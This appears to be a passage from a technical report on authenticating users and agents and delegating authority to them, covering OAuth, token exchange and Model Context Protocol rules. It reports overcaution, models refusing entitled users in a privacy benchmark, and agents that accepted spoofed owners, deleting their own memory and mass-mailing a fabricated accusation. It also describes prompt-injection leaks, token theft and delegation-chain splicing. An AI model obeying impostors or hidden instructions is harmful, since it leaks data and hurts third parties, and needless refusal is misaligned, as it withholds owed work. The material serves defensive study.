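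In the spoofing case, a researcher had repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people, and Ash had refused to deal with him any further. He then changed his Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and tried again in the same channel. Ash checked his Discord user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, and refused.

The researcher kept the false name and opened a new private channel with Ash. The earlier conversation, including the suspicions about him, wasn't part of the model's input there. Ash accepted him as the owner based on the display name and the tone of his messages. At his request, it began preparing to shut down its system and deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and the description of its character. He also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access.

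Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, so that the sender's ID can be compared with it in every channel. They call this a partial remedy because it is specific to Discord, and other platforms may not offer a stable identifier. These agents could also edit their own instructions, so an attacker who got past the check once could have the agent replace the ID. It seems safer to store the ID in the harness's configuration, where the agent can't change it, and to have ordinary code compare the IDs.

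After the two weeks, another researcher used the same method to pose as Chris. She told Ash about an invented emergency in which a named man was trying to harm people, and asked it to spread the warning. Ash sent the accusation to its full mailing list, and within minutes several recipients were asking her about it. This harmed the accused man and the recipients, who had no way to check whether the owner had given the instruction.

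The agents resisted some other approaches. One researcher wrapped requests in fake system commands and administrator tags, and the agent he tested rejected more than fourteen variations. Another emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord and email accounts. Neither agent believed him. They then asked the owner's Discord account for confirmation and treated the reply as proof, although an impostor controlling that account would have given the same reply. They also rejected every other way he offered to prove who he was. An owner who had really lost his accounts would have been unable to prove his identity to the agents, so agents need a recovery procedure that doesn't rely on the channel in doubt.

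A single counterexample shows that an attack is possible, and Shapira and colleagues claim no more than that. Readers can't estimate a success rate from their cases, because the participants were looking for failures, changed their approach as they went and didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers had tried to spoof the owner and failed before one of them found the weakness. Readers can't use the cases to rank the models either, because the agents differed in their owners, tools and tasks. The spoofing succeeded against an agent that used Kimi K2.5. OpenClaw was also at an early stage, and the team upgraded it during the study.

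These limits matter less for the spoofing result because it was caused by missing information. The new channel contained no history, and the agent had no stored identifier to compare with the sender's. Another model might have been more suspicious, but it would have lacked the same information.

### Tests of claims made in conversation

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested identity claims made only in the message text, without a supporting account. The researchers told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 that the user had helped develop the model. None of the five models accepted the claim. The researchers then asked each model to write ten questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user.

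Claude declined because it had no authoritative information to check the answers against. ChatGPT provided questions but wrote that good answers would demonstrate knowledge, not identity, and gave the verdict "cannot verify". Qwen and Mistral wrote technical questions and declared the user verified after receiving detailed answers, which the researchers had prepared from public information and general engineering knowledge. Llama also accepted the user as its developer.

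Each of the three models that accepted the claim had written the questions, graded the answers and drawn the conclusion itself. Abbas and Xu call this failure conversational false authentication. It occurs when Auth_ext(U, R) is 0, meaning no trusted outside system has confirmed that user U has role R, but Auth_M(U, R) is 1, meaning the model's output treats the role as established. Asking more questions cannot fix it, because the answers are only more text from the same unverified person.

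False authentication didn't lead to wider access in these tests. When asked, Qwen and Mistral responded that the verdict gave the user no new privileges, and Llama still refused to reveal passwords and server names. This is mildly reassuring, but the evidence for Qwen and Mistral is limited to self-reports, and the researchers didn't observe any tool use. The paper also gives only one outcome per model, which isn't enough to estimate how often each would fail. An agent that saved "this user is a developer" to its memory might act on it later, which is why Abbas and Xu don't want dialogue to ever create or change a record of identity or permission.

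*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, comes closer to ordinary business use. In its identity-spoofing tasks, a customer support agent has account records and tools for verifying customers, and can issue refunds and change email addresses. One caller claims to be an important customer and demands an urgent refund without verification. Another claims that a manager has authorized a change of email address. In a third task, a legitimate customer completes the verification and asks for a refund. Without this third task, an agent that refused everyone would get a perfect score.

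### A mapping failure at ServiceNow

Ordinary software can also accept a name as proof of identity. ServiceNow sells a platform that companies use for IT support and other internal requests. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can receive messages from outside services such as Slack, so employees don't have to log in to ServiceNow. The platform first authenticates the service that forwards the message, using a secret that works like a password. It then links the person who wrote the message to a ServiceNow account.

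In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that both checks were inadequate in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. Every customer's system had the same secret, which was meant to show that a message came from a service the customer had connected. Anyone who learned the secret could use it with any customer whose connections were active.

The second check linked a sender to an account by email address alone. The platform didn't require a second factor or any other evidence that the sender controlled the account. An outsider who had never logged in could therefore act as any user whose address he knew, including an administrator. This route also bypassed the company's own login protections.

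According to AppOmni, these two faults alone would have let an attacker do little more than send support staff misleading messages under someone else's name. The AI agents made the faults much more serious. ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create records anywhere in a customer's system, and Costello showed that an outsider could use it to get an administrator account. A permission check would not have stopped this, because the administrator he impersonated was allowed to create such accounts. ServiceNow removed the example agent after his report.

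ServiceNow rated the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* lists that score but no assessment by NIST. ServiceNow classified the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, which fits the agent's excessive privileges better than the missing identity checks. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October. It updated most of the systems it hosts, but customers with their own installations had to apply the update themselves.

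The public record appeared on 12 January 2026. Two days later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed exploitation as "none", according to the vulnerability database GCVE. That means the agency had no evidence of attacks at the time, though attacks may have occurred.

AppOmni recommends requiring multi-factor authentication when a platform links accounts, approving agents before deployment and removing unused ones. Ash's model accepted a display name as proof of identity, and ServiceNow's code accepted an email address. Moving the decision from a model into code therefore helps only if the code requires real evidence of identity.

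### When several people share an agent

Suppose the company adds the invoice agent to a chat channel that Alice and Bob both read. Bob works in payroll and is allowed to see salaries, but Alice isn't. Bob asks the agent for the finance team's salaries. The chat service has authenticated his account and the platform has mapped it correctly, but if the agent answers in the channel, Alice will see the salaries too.

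Checking who asked a question is not enough, because other people may see the answer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a chief financial officer's agent that answers questions in a shared channel. Because the agent has the officer's permissions, it may reveal salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. OAuth works from one person's permissions and has no standard way to limit an agent to the permissions that everyone in the channel shares.

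One could tell the model who may know what and leave the decision to it. Yang and colleagues tested this with 26 models. In one scenario, a model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and receives requests from several people, some of whom falsely claim authorization. The researchers tell the model each person's role, so it doesn't have to infer it. They score the model on privacy (whether it withholds information from people without access) and utility (whether it helps people with access).

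GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility, so it often failed people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem, with 77.3 for privacy and 97.5 for utility. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, did well on both, at 98.1 and 92.9. Privacy also tended to decline as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a short test would have made it look safer than it was. Changing how names were formatted in the text made little difference.

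The scenarios were synthetic and another model played the users, so these scores don't predict leak rates in a real company. But they show that correctly labeling each message isn't enough to make a model enforce permissions consistently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of summaries of meetings with several participants, despite explicit privacy instructions. The paper attributes this partly to developers training models mostly on conversations with a single user.

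People who share an agent can also give it conflicting instructions. In another of Yang and colleagues' scenarios, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks the agent to continue it. The models had to select the valid instructions by authority and then carry them out. The best models selected well, but conflict still made them worse at carrying out the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied the selected instructions 94.2% of the time when users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't. Yang and colleagues warn against copying the test's fixed ranking of people into real systems, because a company's most senior employee isn't necessarily the one who should decide on a payment. They want authority to come from explicit rules about ownership and delegation.

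A stricter way to control access to information is to check permissions in code before the model receives anything. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, proposes that an assistant use a document only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. In the payroll example, the agent could retrieve only what both Alice and Bob may see, so it would have to give Bob the salaries in a private conversation.

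Email recipients are part of the audience too. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob sends Alice a friendly message asking her to suggest a day for a meeting. The message also contains hidden instructions for her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. The revenue is 7 million dollars, so the assistant drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice reads the draft, finds nothing wrong and sends it. A filter for confidential figures in outgoing mail would probably miss the leak too. Under the proposed rule, the assistant would not have received the revenue figure, because Bob has no access to it.

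The same rule would have kept the supplier ledger from the stranger who asked for it by email, but it would also keep it from a genuine outside auditor, who has no account in the company's systems. Bhatt and colleagues handle this by letting Alice explicitly consent when she reviews the draft. An assistant that sends mail without review has to leave the document out. The protection depends on accurate access lists and on identifying every recipient before the system retrieves anything. Identifying them all is difficult if the agent can decide later to forward its work to someone else.

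Training can leak information between users in the same way, since a model trained on confidential documents may reproduce their contents for anyone who uses it. Bhatt and colleagues therefore give a person access to such a model only if that person is allowed to read all of its confidential training documents. If a model were trained on all of a company's files, almost nobody might qualify, so their method looks for groups of people and documents in which every person is allowed to read every document. Microsoft uses an initial version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on a company's own data.

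An agent's memory needs a similar rule, because something the agent learned in one conversation may turn up in another. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) records the audience, Aud(m), that was present when the agent learned each item m. The harness may put m into the model's input only if V(C) ⊆ Aud(m), where V(C) is the set of people who can read the current conversation C. This means every current reader must have been in the original audience.

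If Alice and Bob discuss a bonus with the agent in private, the agent can use that information the next time the two of them talk to it, but not after Carol joins. If it learns something with all three present, it can still use it after Carol leaves. If the harness can't determine who is reading, it supplies only public information. The rule also prevents text that an attacker plants in the agent's memory from reaching anyone who wasn't in the conversation where it was planted, but the text can still mislead the people who were.

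Liu found no forbidden items in the model's input in 79 synthetic scenarios. The rule excludes such items by design, so the result checks that the software applies the rule correctly but is weak evidence of how well it would perform in real use. The rule also blocks some harmless uses. If Alice tells Bob and Carol the same news in separate conversations, the agent can't mention it when all three are together, although everyone already knows. Liu accepts this because relaxing the rule would require judging the content of memories, which could introduce new leaks. The rule also assumes that the chat service correctly identifies everyone in the conversation. If the service has wrongly linked a stranger's account to Bob, the stranger gets access to what the agent learned in conversations that included Bob.

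## Recording that the agent acts for a particular user

The chat service can identify Alice, and a workload credential can identify her agent. Before the accounting system lets the agent read invoices in her name, it also needs evidence that she authorized this. The agent can't supply that evidence alone, because any program can claim to be working for Alice.

### The logic of "speaks for"

Four researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation worked out what evidence is enough long before AI agents existed. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, described a logic for deciding who is behind a request that has passed through several machines. It uses four expressions:

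- "A says s" means that a computer may proceed as though A had made the statement s, even if A never uttered it.
- "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, means that if A says something, the computer may conclude that B says it too. A key that only Alice holds speaks for Alice.
- "A quoting B", written A|B, covers reported speech. A|B says s exactly when A says that B says s. B may never have said it, since A could be mistaken or lying.
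- "A for B" means A acting on behalf of B, who has delegated to A the right to do so.

Suppose the accounting system receives a request to read invoice 1047, which the agent presents as coming from Alice. The agent has signed it with its key K. The system can then reason as follows:

1. The signature is valid, so K says that Alice says "read invoice 1047".
2. The agent's credential shows that K speaks for the agent. Therefore Agent|Alice says "read invoice 1047".
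3. Alice has signed a grant. In the logic, Alice says (Agent|Alice ⇒ Agent for Alice).
4. The agent has accepted the grant by making the same statement while quoting her: Agent|Alice says (Agent|Alice ⇒ Agent for Alice).
5. An axiom holds that Alice and the quoting agent together speak for the delegated agent: Alice ∧ Agent|Alice ⇒ Agent for Alice. A further rule, called handoff, lets anyone who speaks for a principal appoint someone else to do so. Together, Alice and the agent have made such an appointment, so Agent|Alice ⇒ Agent for Alice.
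6. The quoting agent made the request, so the system concludes that (Agent for Alice) says "read invoice 1047".

The system then looks for "Agent for Alice" on the invoice's access list, which records who may do what with it.

If Alice never signed the grant, the system can still conclude that the agent says Alice wants the invoice. It can't conclude "Agent for Alice says", because the appointment requires a statement from Alice and the agent has only quoted her. A thief's program with its own valid credential could produce the same result by inserting Alice's name into its requests.

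The derivation also fails without the agent's acceptance. Lampson and colleagues require it because the agent adds its own authority to Alice's, and it shouldn't do this by accident. Unlike Hardy's compiler, the agent has to indicate which authority it is using, by quoting Alice in requests it makes for her but not in requests it makes for itself.

The researchers built a system on this logic, and 50 colleagues used it by default. In their worked example, an accounting program reads a file for a user, and the file's access list names the program and the user together. Grants lasted about 30 minutes, and the program had to ask for a renewal before they ran out. To revoke a grant, the user's side stopped renewing it. The need for renewal was awkward for jobs that had to continue after the user logged out, and an agent that works overnight has the same difficulty. Lampson and colleagues suggested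 a separate, always-available service to renew grants for such jobs, but had not worked out the details.

All six steps would also hold if the stranger's email led the agent to request the supplier ledger. A narrower grant would help. Lampson and colleagues mention versions of "speaks for" that apply only to requests to read or only to one file.

### How OAuth records the grant

OAuth does something similar without asking Alice to sign logical formulas. When she connects the agent to the accounting system, the harness opens her browser at the authorization server, with a request that names the agent, the accounting system and the access requested. Alice signs in there, so the agent never receives her password. If she approves, the server sends her browser back to the harness with a one-time code. The harness passes this code to the authorization server over a separate connection, authenticates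 as the agent and receives an access token.

A safeguard called PKCE is meant to stop an attacker who intercepts the code from redeeming it. The harness generates a secret, sends only a digest of it with the first request, and reveals the secret when it redeems the code. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires PKCE for clients that connect agents to tools.

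Many authorization servers issue tokens as signed text records, which a program can decode into named values called claims. With invented values, the token for Alice's agent might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "alice-4821",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "aud": "https://accounting.company.example",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1791367200
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the authorization server that signed the token. The subject, `sub`, is Alice's permanent identifier in the staff directory, and `client_id` is the program that requested the token. The audience, `aud`, is the only service that should accept the token. The scope lets the agent read invoices but not change or pay them. The token expires at 10:00 UTC on 7 October 2026, which `exp` gives in seconds since the start of 1970.

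When a request arrives at 09:42, the accounting system checks the token's signature, confirms that `aud` contains its own address and that the token hasn't expired, and compares the requested action with the scope. If the agent tries to pay an invoice, the system rejects the request because the scope doesn't include that action. The payroll system would reject the same token because `aud` doesn't contain the payroll system's address.

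Alice's approval corresponds to her grant in the 1992 logic, and the agent's separate authentication roughly corresponds to the agent's acceptance. But here the authorization server signs the record, so the accounting system has to trust that server about both parties. An attacker who controlled the server could issue a token in Alice's name without asking her. If this is a bearer token, the derivation also loses the step that ties the request to the agent's key, so the accounting system can identify the program that received the token but not the one presenting it.

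The `client_id` also may not distinguish one customer's agents from another's, because a software company may register its assistant once and use that registration for every customer. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications don't represent delegated actors consistently, so companies rely on private conventions. The draft records the registration, the person who authorized the access and the agent that uses it in three separate claims, and labels each one by type of entity. It is an individual proposal that the IETF has not endorsed.

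### Exchanging one token for another

If Alice has already signed in to the company's assistant, it holds a token that names her. The agent can trade this token for one that the accounting system accepts, so she doesn't have to go through another approval screen for each service. *RFC 8693*, the token exchange standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how to do this and distinguishes delegation from impersonation.

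The agent sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token represents Alice, for whom it wants access, and the actor token represents the agent. The request also names the accounting system and asks for `invoices:read`. Alice's token may contain a `may_act` claim, which lists who is allowed to act for her:

```json
"may_act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
```

The authorization server validates both tokens and can check that the actor matches this claim. If another program obtained Alice's token and sent it with its own actor token, the names would differ and the server could refuse the request. The server should also authenticate the program that requests the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for tokens for other services.

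If the server approves, it issues a token whose `sub` is still Alice, with an added claim for the actor:

```json
"sub": "alice-4821",
"act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
```

The accounting system can use both names, for example by letting Alice approve payments herself but refusing the same request when `act` names an agent. When authority passes through several agents, the `act` claims are nested, as covered in the discussion of delegation chains.

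For impersonation, the agent sends only Alice's token. The server issues a token with the same subject, audience, scope and expiry but no `act` claim. The accounting system returns the same invoice in both cases, but its log differs:

```text
Delegation:     09:42  read invoice 1047  subject=alice-4821  actor=invoice-agent
Impersonation:  09:42  read invoice 1047  subject=alice-4821
```

An investigator who starts from the impersonation log might still identify the agent from the authorization server's records, or from a `client_id` if the token has one and the accounting system logged it. But the investigator would first have to suspect that an agent was involved.

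Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether to issue a token that names both the user and the agent, so sending an actor token doesn't guarantee a record of delegation. An operator that relies on the `act` claim should check that its server adds it.

Under the standard, an agent that requests several scopes for several services in one exchange is asking for every scope at every service. A request to read and write at both the accounting system and the document archive covers all four combinations, even if the agent only needs to read one and write to the other. Also, if Alice's original token is revoked at 09:45, the exchanged token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass on the revocation. This is much less serious when the token is short-lived, as in the standard's example of a token for a back-end service, which lasts one minute.

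### What the agent may do for Alice

A token that names Alice and her agent doesn't by itself settle what the agent may do. A rule that would refuse her earlier request for the salary list permits an action only if Alice may do it, the agent may do it, and she granted it:

effective permission = (what Alice may do) ∩ (what the agent may do) ∩ (what Alice granted)

The symbol ∩ means the actions that appear in all of the sets. Suppose the company lets its invoice agent read financial and payroll records and send mail, but never approve payments. Alice, hoping to save time, has ticked nearly every box on the approval screen:

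| Action | Alice may | Agent may | Alice granted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the payroll database | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Approve a payment | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read supplier contracts | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Mail the ledger to an outside address | Yes | Yes | Yes, under "send mail" | Allowed |

The payroll system has to look up Alice's own rights to refuse the payroll request, because the token might contain the scope `payroll:read`. If the system skips this lookup, the agent becomes a confused deputy even though its token is valid.

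The three sets are usually stored in different places: Alice's rights in the staff directory or the accounting system, the agent's in the operator's policy, and the grant in the token. They also change at different times. If Alice moves to another department at noon, a service that looks up her rights for each request will apply the change at once, but one that relies on the token alone will keep allowing what it allowed that morning until the token expires.

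The stranger's request for the ledger still succeeds because the grant to send mail is too broad. If Alice had granted "send mail within the company", the same rule would have blocked it.

### Writing the grant in ordinary language

Most people would find it hard to write a precise grant in the form that services check. They are more likely to tell an agent, "Deal with my invoices, but don't send anything outside the company." A limit in the prompt, like the flight budget in the earlier example, doesn't reach the receiving service. An operator can block whole websites or tools instead, but South and colleagues call this control coarse.

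Their framework uses three tokens. A user ID token identifies Alice. It comes from OpenID Connect, a protocol that adds verified login information to OAuth. An agent ID token describes the agent and may include its capabilities and known limitations. A delegation token links the other two and states what the agent may do for Alice.

The strength of Alice's ID token depends on how her identity was verified. South and colleagues would allow an ordinary email account, an account within an organisation or a more robust digital identity. An email account may be enough to let an agent read a calendar, but a bank would presumably want stronger proof of her identity.

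For the limits, they propose translating plain-language permissions into access rules that software can enforce and people can audit. Alice's sentence might become:

```text
allow  read    invoices
allow  send    mail      if every recipient is at company.example
deny   send    mail      otherwise
```

The mail service can apply these rules without interpreting her sentence, and they would have prevented the ledger from being sent. But a person or a model has to translate her sentence into rules, and may get it wrong. For example, "outside the company" might or might not include the firm's external accountants. If a model writes the rule, Alice or an administrator needs to read it before it takes effect. It is still better to make this judgement once, before the agent has read any stranger's mail, than to leave it to the model each time a message arrives.

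South and colleagues also suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for separate parts of a person's life, such as work and personal use, so that a service rejects actions that cross the boundary. This should work when the agent presents its personal credential to the company's archive. It is harder to stop the case they give as an example, in which an assistant uses information from work documents to fill in a personal form. The service that receives the form gets a valid personal credential and some text, with no evidence of where the text came from. To prevent this, the harness would have to keep work and personal information apart.

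### Access to another company's service

Suppose Alice's company uses an expenses service run by another firm. The service has its own authorization server, which didn't issue her company's tokens and has no reason to accept them. Alice could approve the connection in her browser, as before. But with forty employees, several agents and dozens of outside services, employees would have to click through a great many approval screens, and the company may not know which connections they have made.

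Many companies already have an identity provider, a system through which employees sign in to outside services with one company login. The expenses service trusts this provider to confirm who Alice is when she signs in. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, an IETF draft, extends that trust to the agent's access. (JWT, or JSON Web Token, is the format of the signed tokens shown above.)

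Alice signs in to her agent through the identity provider, and the agent receives an ID token that names her. The agent's harness sends this token to the provider in a token exchange and requests access to the expenses service. The provider checks whether company policy allows the agent to use that service for Alice. If it does, the provider signs a short-lived assertion that names Alice, the agent's client and the expenses service's authorization server. The harness presents the assertion to that server and authenticates as the agent. The server verifies the provider's signature, finds Alice's account and issues its own access token, which the agent can use to read her expenses.

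The other company's authorization server uses the assertion as evidence when deciding what access to grant. The assertion alone doesn't give access to the expenses records. This arrangement also keeps each company's tokens within its own systems.

Alice may never see an approval screen in this process. Her employer's policy replaces her consent, so "what Alice granted" in the intersection becomes what an administrator granted on her behalf. This seems reasonable for company expenses but would be a poor fit for Alice's private bank account. It gives the company one place to cut off an agent, but it also makes the identity provider a more valuable target, because anyone who controls it can get access for any employee at every service that trusts it.

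The Model Context Protocol supports this arrangement under the name Enterprise-Managed Authorization. According to Descope, a company that sells identity software, the July 2026 revision is the first official version of the protocol's specification to include it.

### The rules for connecting agents to tools

Many agents use these mechanisms through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines the program that offers tools as an OAuth resource server and the agent's side as an OAuth client. Authorization is optional, so a developer can publish a server that accepts requests from anyone and still comply with the protocol. The rules apply only to servers reached over the web. A server on the user's own machine gets its credentials from that machine's settings.

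For servers that do use authorization, the most important rule is that each server must reject tokens that weren't issued for it. The client must therefore name the intended server, called the audience, whenever it asks for a token. Suppose Alice's agent uses a weather tool from an unknown developer and an invoice tool. If both tools accepted the same token, the weather tool's developer could copy it from a request and use it to read her invoices.

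This protection depends on the authorization server putting the audience into the token. Clients must name the tool server even if the authorization server ignores that information. If the authorization server leaves the audience out, the tool server must establish in some other way that the token was meant for it, or reject the request.

Tool servers must also not pass on the tokens they receive. If the invoice tool needs data from the accounting system, it must obtain a separate token from that system's authorization server rather than forward the agent's token. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) gives two reasons. First, controls such as request limits may depend on the token's audience, and a client that can use its token directly with the accounting system bypasses any controls the tool applies. Second, the tool may be unable to tell its clients apart when another system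 issued their tokens, which makes the audit trail unreliable.

Using a separate token can also create a confused deputy problem. Suppose the invoice tool is registered with the accounting system under one fixed `client_id`, which Alice has already approved. An attacker registers his own program with the tool and sends Alice a link that starts a new connection. Because she has already approved the tool's `client_id`, the accounting system skips the consent screen, and the resulting authorization code goes to the attacker. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires such a tool to get Alice's consent for each newly registered client before contacting the other service.

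Agents connect to more services than most applications do, which gives attackers another way to target them. A malicious authorization server may try to trick the client into sending it a code that a legitimate server issued. The client has to record which server it started with and, if the response names its issuer, check that they match. Authorization servers should include the issuer's name but don't yet have to, although a later revision of the Model Context Protocol is expected to require it.

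Scope is harder to keep narrow. A tool server should specify to the client which permissions the current operation needs. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope the server advertises, which is safe only if the developer kept that list short. When an agent needs more access during a task, it requests a new token with the scopes it requested before plus the new ones. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that agents' tasks may span several systems, run for a long time and need further privileges along the way. Keeping the old scopes avoids breaking such a task halfway through, but an agent that needed write access for one minute may still have it hours later.

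Long tasks also outlast short-lived access tokens. OAuth therefore provides refresh tokens, longer-lived credentials that the client can exchange for new access tokens while the user is away. They provide much of the renewal service that Lampson and colleagues left unfinished, but they are also more valuable to a thief than access tokens.

### How many tool servers check their callers?

Many MCP servers that can be reached from the public internet have missing or flawed authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found about 7,973 live servers through search engines that index internet-connected systems, and 40.55% of them exposed their tools without any authentication. The researchers then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. Many of the flaws came from common features of MCP deployments,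 such as letting any client register itself. Nine of the flaws received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers by interacting with them and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Some of those 380 required an API key or a fixed bearer token, so the share with no authentication is lower. But the fixed tokens the researchers reported to developers were often predictable or empty, which protects a server no better than having no token. In a wider pool of 640 servers, the researchers counted 687 tools that advertised the ability to run operating-system commands and required no credential, so anyone who can reach one of these tools can run commands on its machine.

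Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that a scan by the security company Knostic found 1,862 servers. Knostic's staff checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools to callers who hadn't authenticated. Listing a tool is less serious than running it, and some of these servers may have required a credential to run one. Knostic sells security products, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

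None of these figures is an estimate for MCP servers in general. Search engines miss servers inside company networks, some of which may be better protected. The researchers ran the OAuth tests on the 119 servers they could test, which were not a random sample. A public server that only supplies weather forecasts may not need to authenticate anyone. Even so, the OAuth result is discouraging, because the developers of those servers had tried to follow the protocol's recommendations.

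### What a stolen token permits

Drift, an AI chat agent made by the software company Salesloft, talks to potential customers on companies' websites. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for these connections. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker used stolen tokens between 8 and 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce systems. Google said the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

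Somebody at each company had already signed in and approved Drift, so the attacker didn't need any customer's password or a code from an employee's phone. The attacker used genuine tokens at the service they were meant for, so an audience check would not have stopped the attack. To Salesforce, the requests appeared to come from an application that the customer had authorized. The Model Context Protocol warns that requests made with stolen tokens appear legitimate to the service that receives them.

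The scope limited what the attacker could take, but Drift needed fairly wide access to customer records to do its job. Short-lived access tokens would have helped only if he had no refresh tokens to get new ones. Even proof of possession might not have stopped him. Salesloft later said that he had got into Drift's cloud environment and taken the tokens there, so he might have been able to take or use any keys stored there too.

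Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, which ended this access but also cut off every legitimate connection. The attacker had searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys that people had pasted into them, such as in support requests. Those credentials were unrelated to Drift, so revoking its tokens did not disable them, and each affected company had to find and replace its own.

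## Passing authority along a chain of agents

Drift acted directly for each company that had approved it. Agents can also delegate work to other agents, so a request may pass through several programs before it reaches the service that holds the data.

Suppose invoice 1047 charges Alice's company for 500 chairs, but the warehouse counted 450. Alice asks her agent to find out why, and it gives the job to a research agent that her company also runs. The research agent contacts the supplier's agent, which requests the delivery record from the supplier's delivery system. The sequence from Alice to the supplier's agent, which makes the last request, is a delegation chain.

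Before releasing the record, the delivery system needs to verify three things:

- Alice began the chain.
- Somebody entitled to do so permitted each handover.
- No agent passed on wider authority than it had received.

Engineers call the last property attenuation. If Alice's agent may look into only one invoice, the research agent shouldn't have access to every order the company has placed when it contacts the supplier.

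### What a nested token records

Each agent can exchange the token it received for one that the next service accepts. The authorization server can record each exchange by placing the existing `act` claim inside a new one. The delivery system might then receive a token with these claims:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice-4821",
  "aud": "https://deliveries.supplier.example",
  "scope": "deliveries:read",
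  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "research-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, the supplier's agent. The innermost identifies Alice's agent, which acted first. Two companies might each have a `research-agent`, so a real token may also need to include the issuer of each identity.

In RFC 8693, Jones and colleagues require a service to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. They call earlier actors in this history "informational only". The delivery system may refuse the request because of who Alice is, because the scope is too narrow, or because it doesn't accept the supplier's agent. It may not refuse because the research agent appears in the history, even if that agent has caused trouble before. Only the authorization server could refuse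 for that reason, by declining to issue the token.

The history is therefore mainly useful to investigators, and even for them it is incomplete, because an `act` claim identifies an actor but doesn't state the limits on what that actor could do. An investigator could see that the research agent took part, but not whether it had access to one order or to all of them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues make this criticism in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (2026), and add that the authorization server writes the claim alone, without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. The 1992 logic of "speaks for" required statements from both Alice and her agent to reach the equivalent conclusion.

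### Joining valid tokens into a false chain

Chiradeep (2026) warned the IETF's OAuth mailing list in February that an attacker could combine genuine tokens into a record of a delegation that never happened. The accompanying write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, explains the method.

In a token exchange, the authorization server checks that the user's subject token and the agent's actor token are both valid, but the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task. Suppose an attacker controls the research agent, which holds a genuine token for Alice's task. He finds a genuine actor token for the payroll agent, which works only for Bob, in a log. He submits the two together, and the server issues a correctly signed token:

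```json
"sub": "alice-4821",
"act": {
  "sub": "payroll-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

According to this token, the research agent handed Alice's task to the payroll agent, which in fact has never worked for her.

The danger remains despite the rule that earlier actors are informational, because the false name is the current actor's. If a service gives the payroll agent more access than the research agent, the attacker gains that extra access. If the service also looks up Alice's own rights, the attacker can't exceed them. Binding the new token to the payroll agent's key would stop the attacker from using it unless he also had the key. Even if he gains no access, the log will list the wrong agent as the actor.

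The write-up also covers a case without theft, in which the payroll agent cooperates and supplies its own token. The record is then arguably accurate, since the research agent did hand over the task, but nobody had permitted the handover.

The write-up rates the weakness as critical for systems that use the chain for access decisions or audits. It argues from the text of the standard and three invented scenarios, and reports no test against a working authorization server. Chiradeep wrote in March that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream server checks a chain's integrity.

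Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a draft about agents that act for users, agreed there was a gap. She suggested requiring the subject token's audience to match the actor token's subject. Alice's token would then name the research agent as its audience, and the server would reject it if it arrived with the payroll agent's token. She didn't want to list every permitted agent in advance, because an agent often discovers which helpers it needs only during the task.

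Chiradeep supported the matching rule but found that the research agent could get around it by first requesting a token from the server whose audience is the payroll agent. To prevent this, the server has to decide at each handover whether the research agent may pass Alice's task to that particular agent. Every handover then needs a round trip to the server, so a server outage stops all handovers. The names may also fail to match when nothing is wrong, for example if the token names the research agent as a service while the actor token names one of its running copies.

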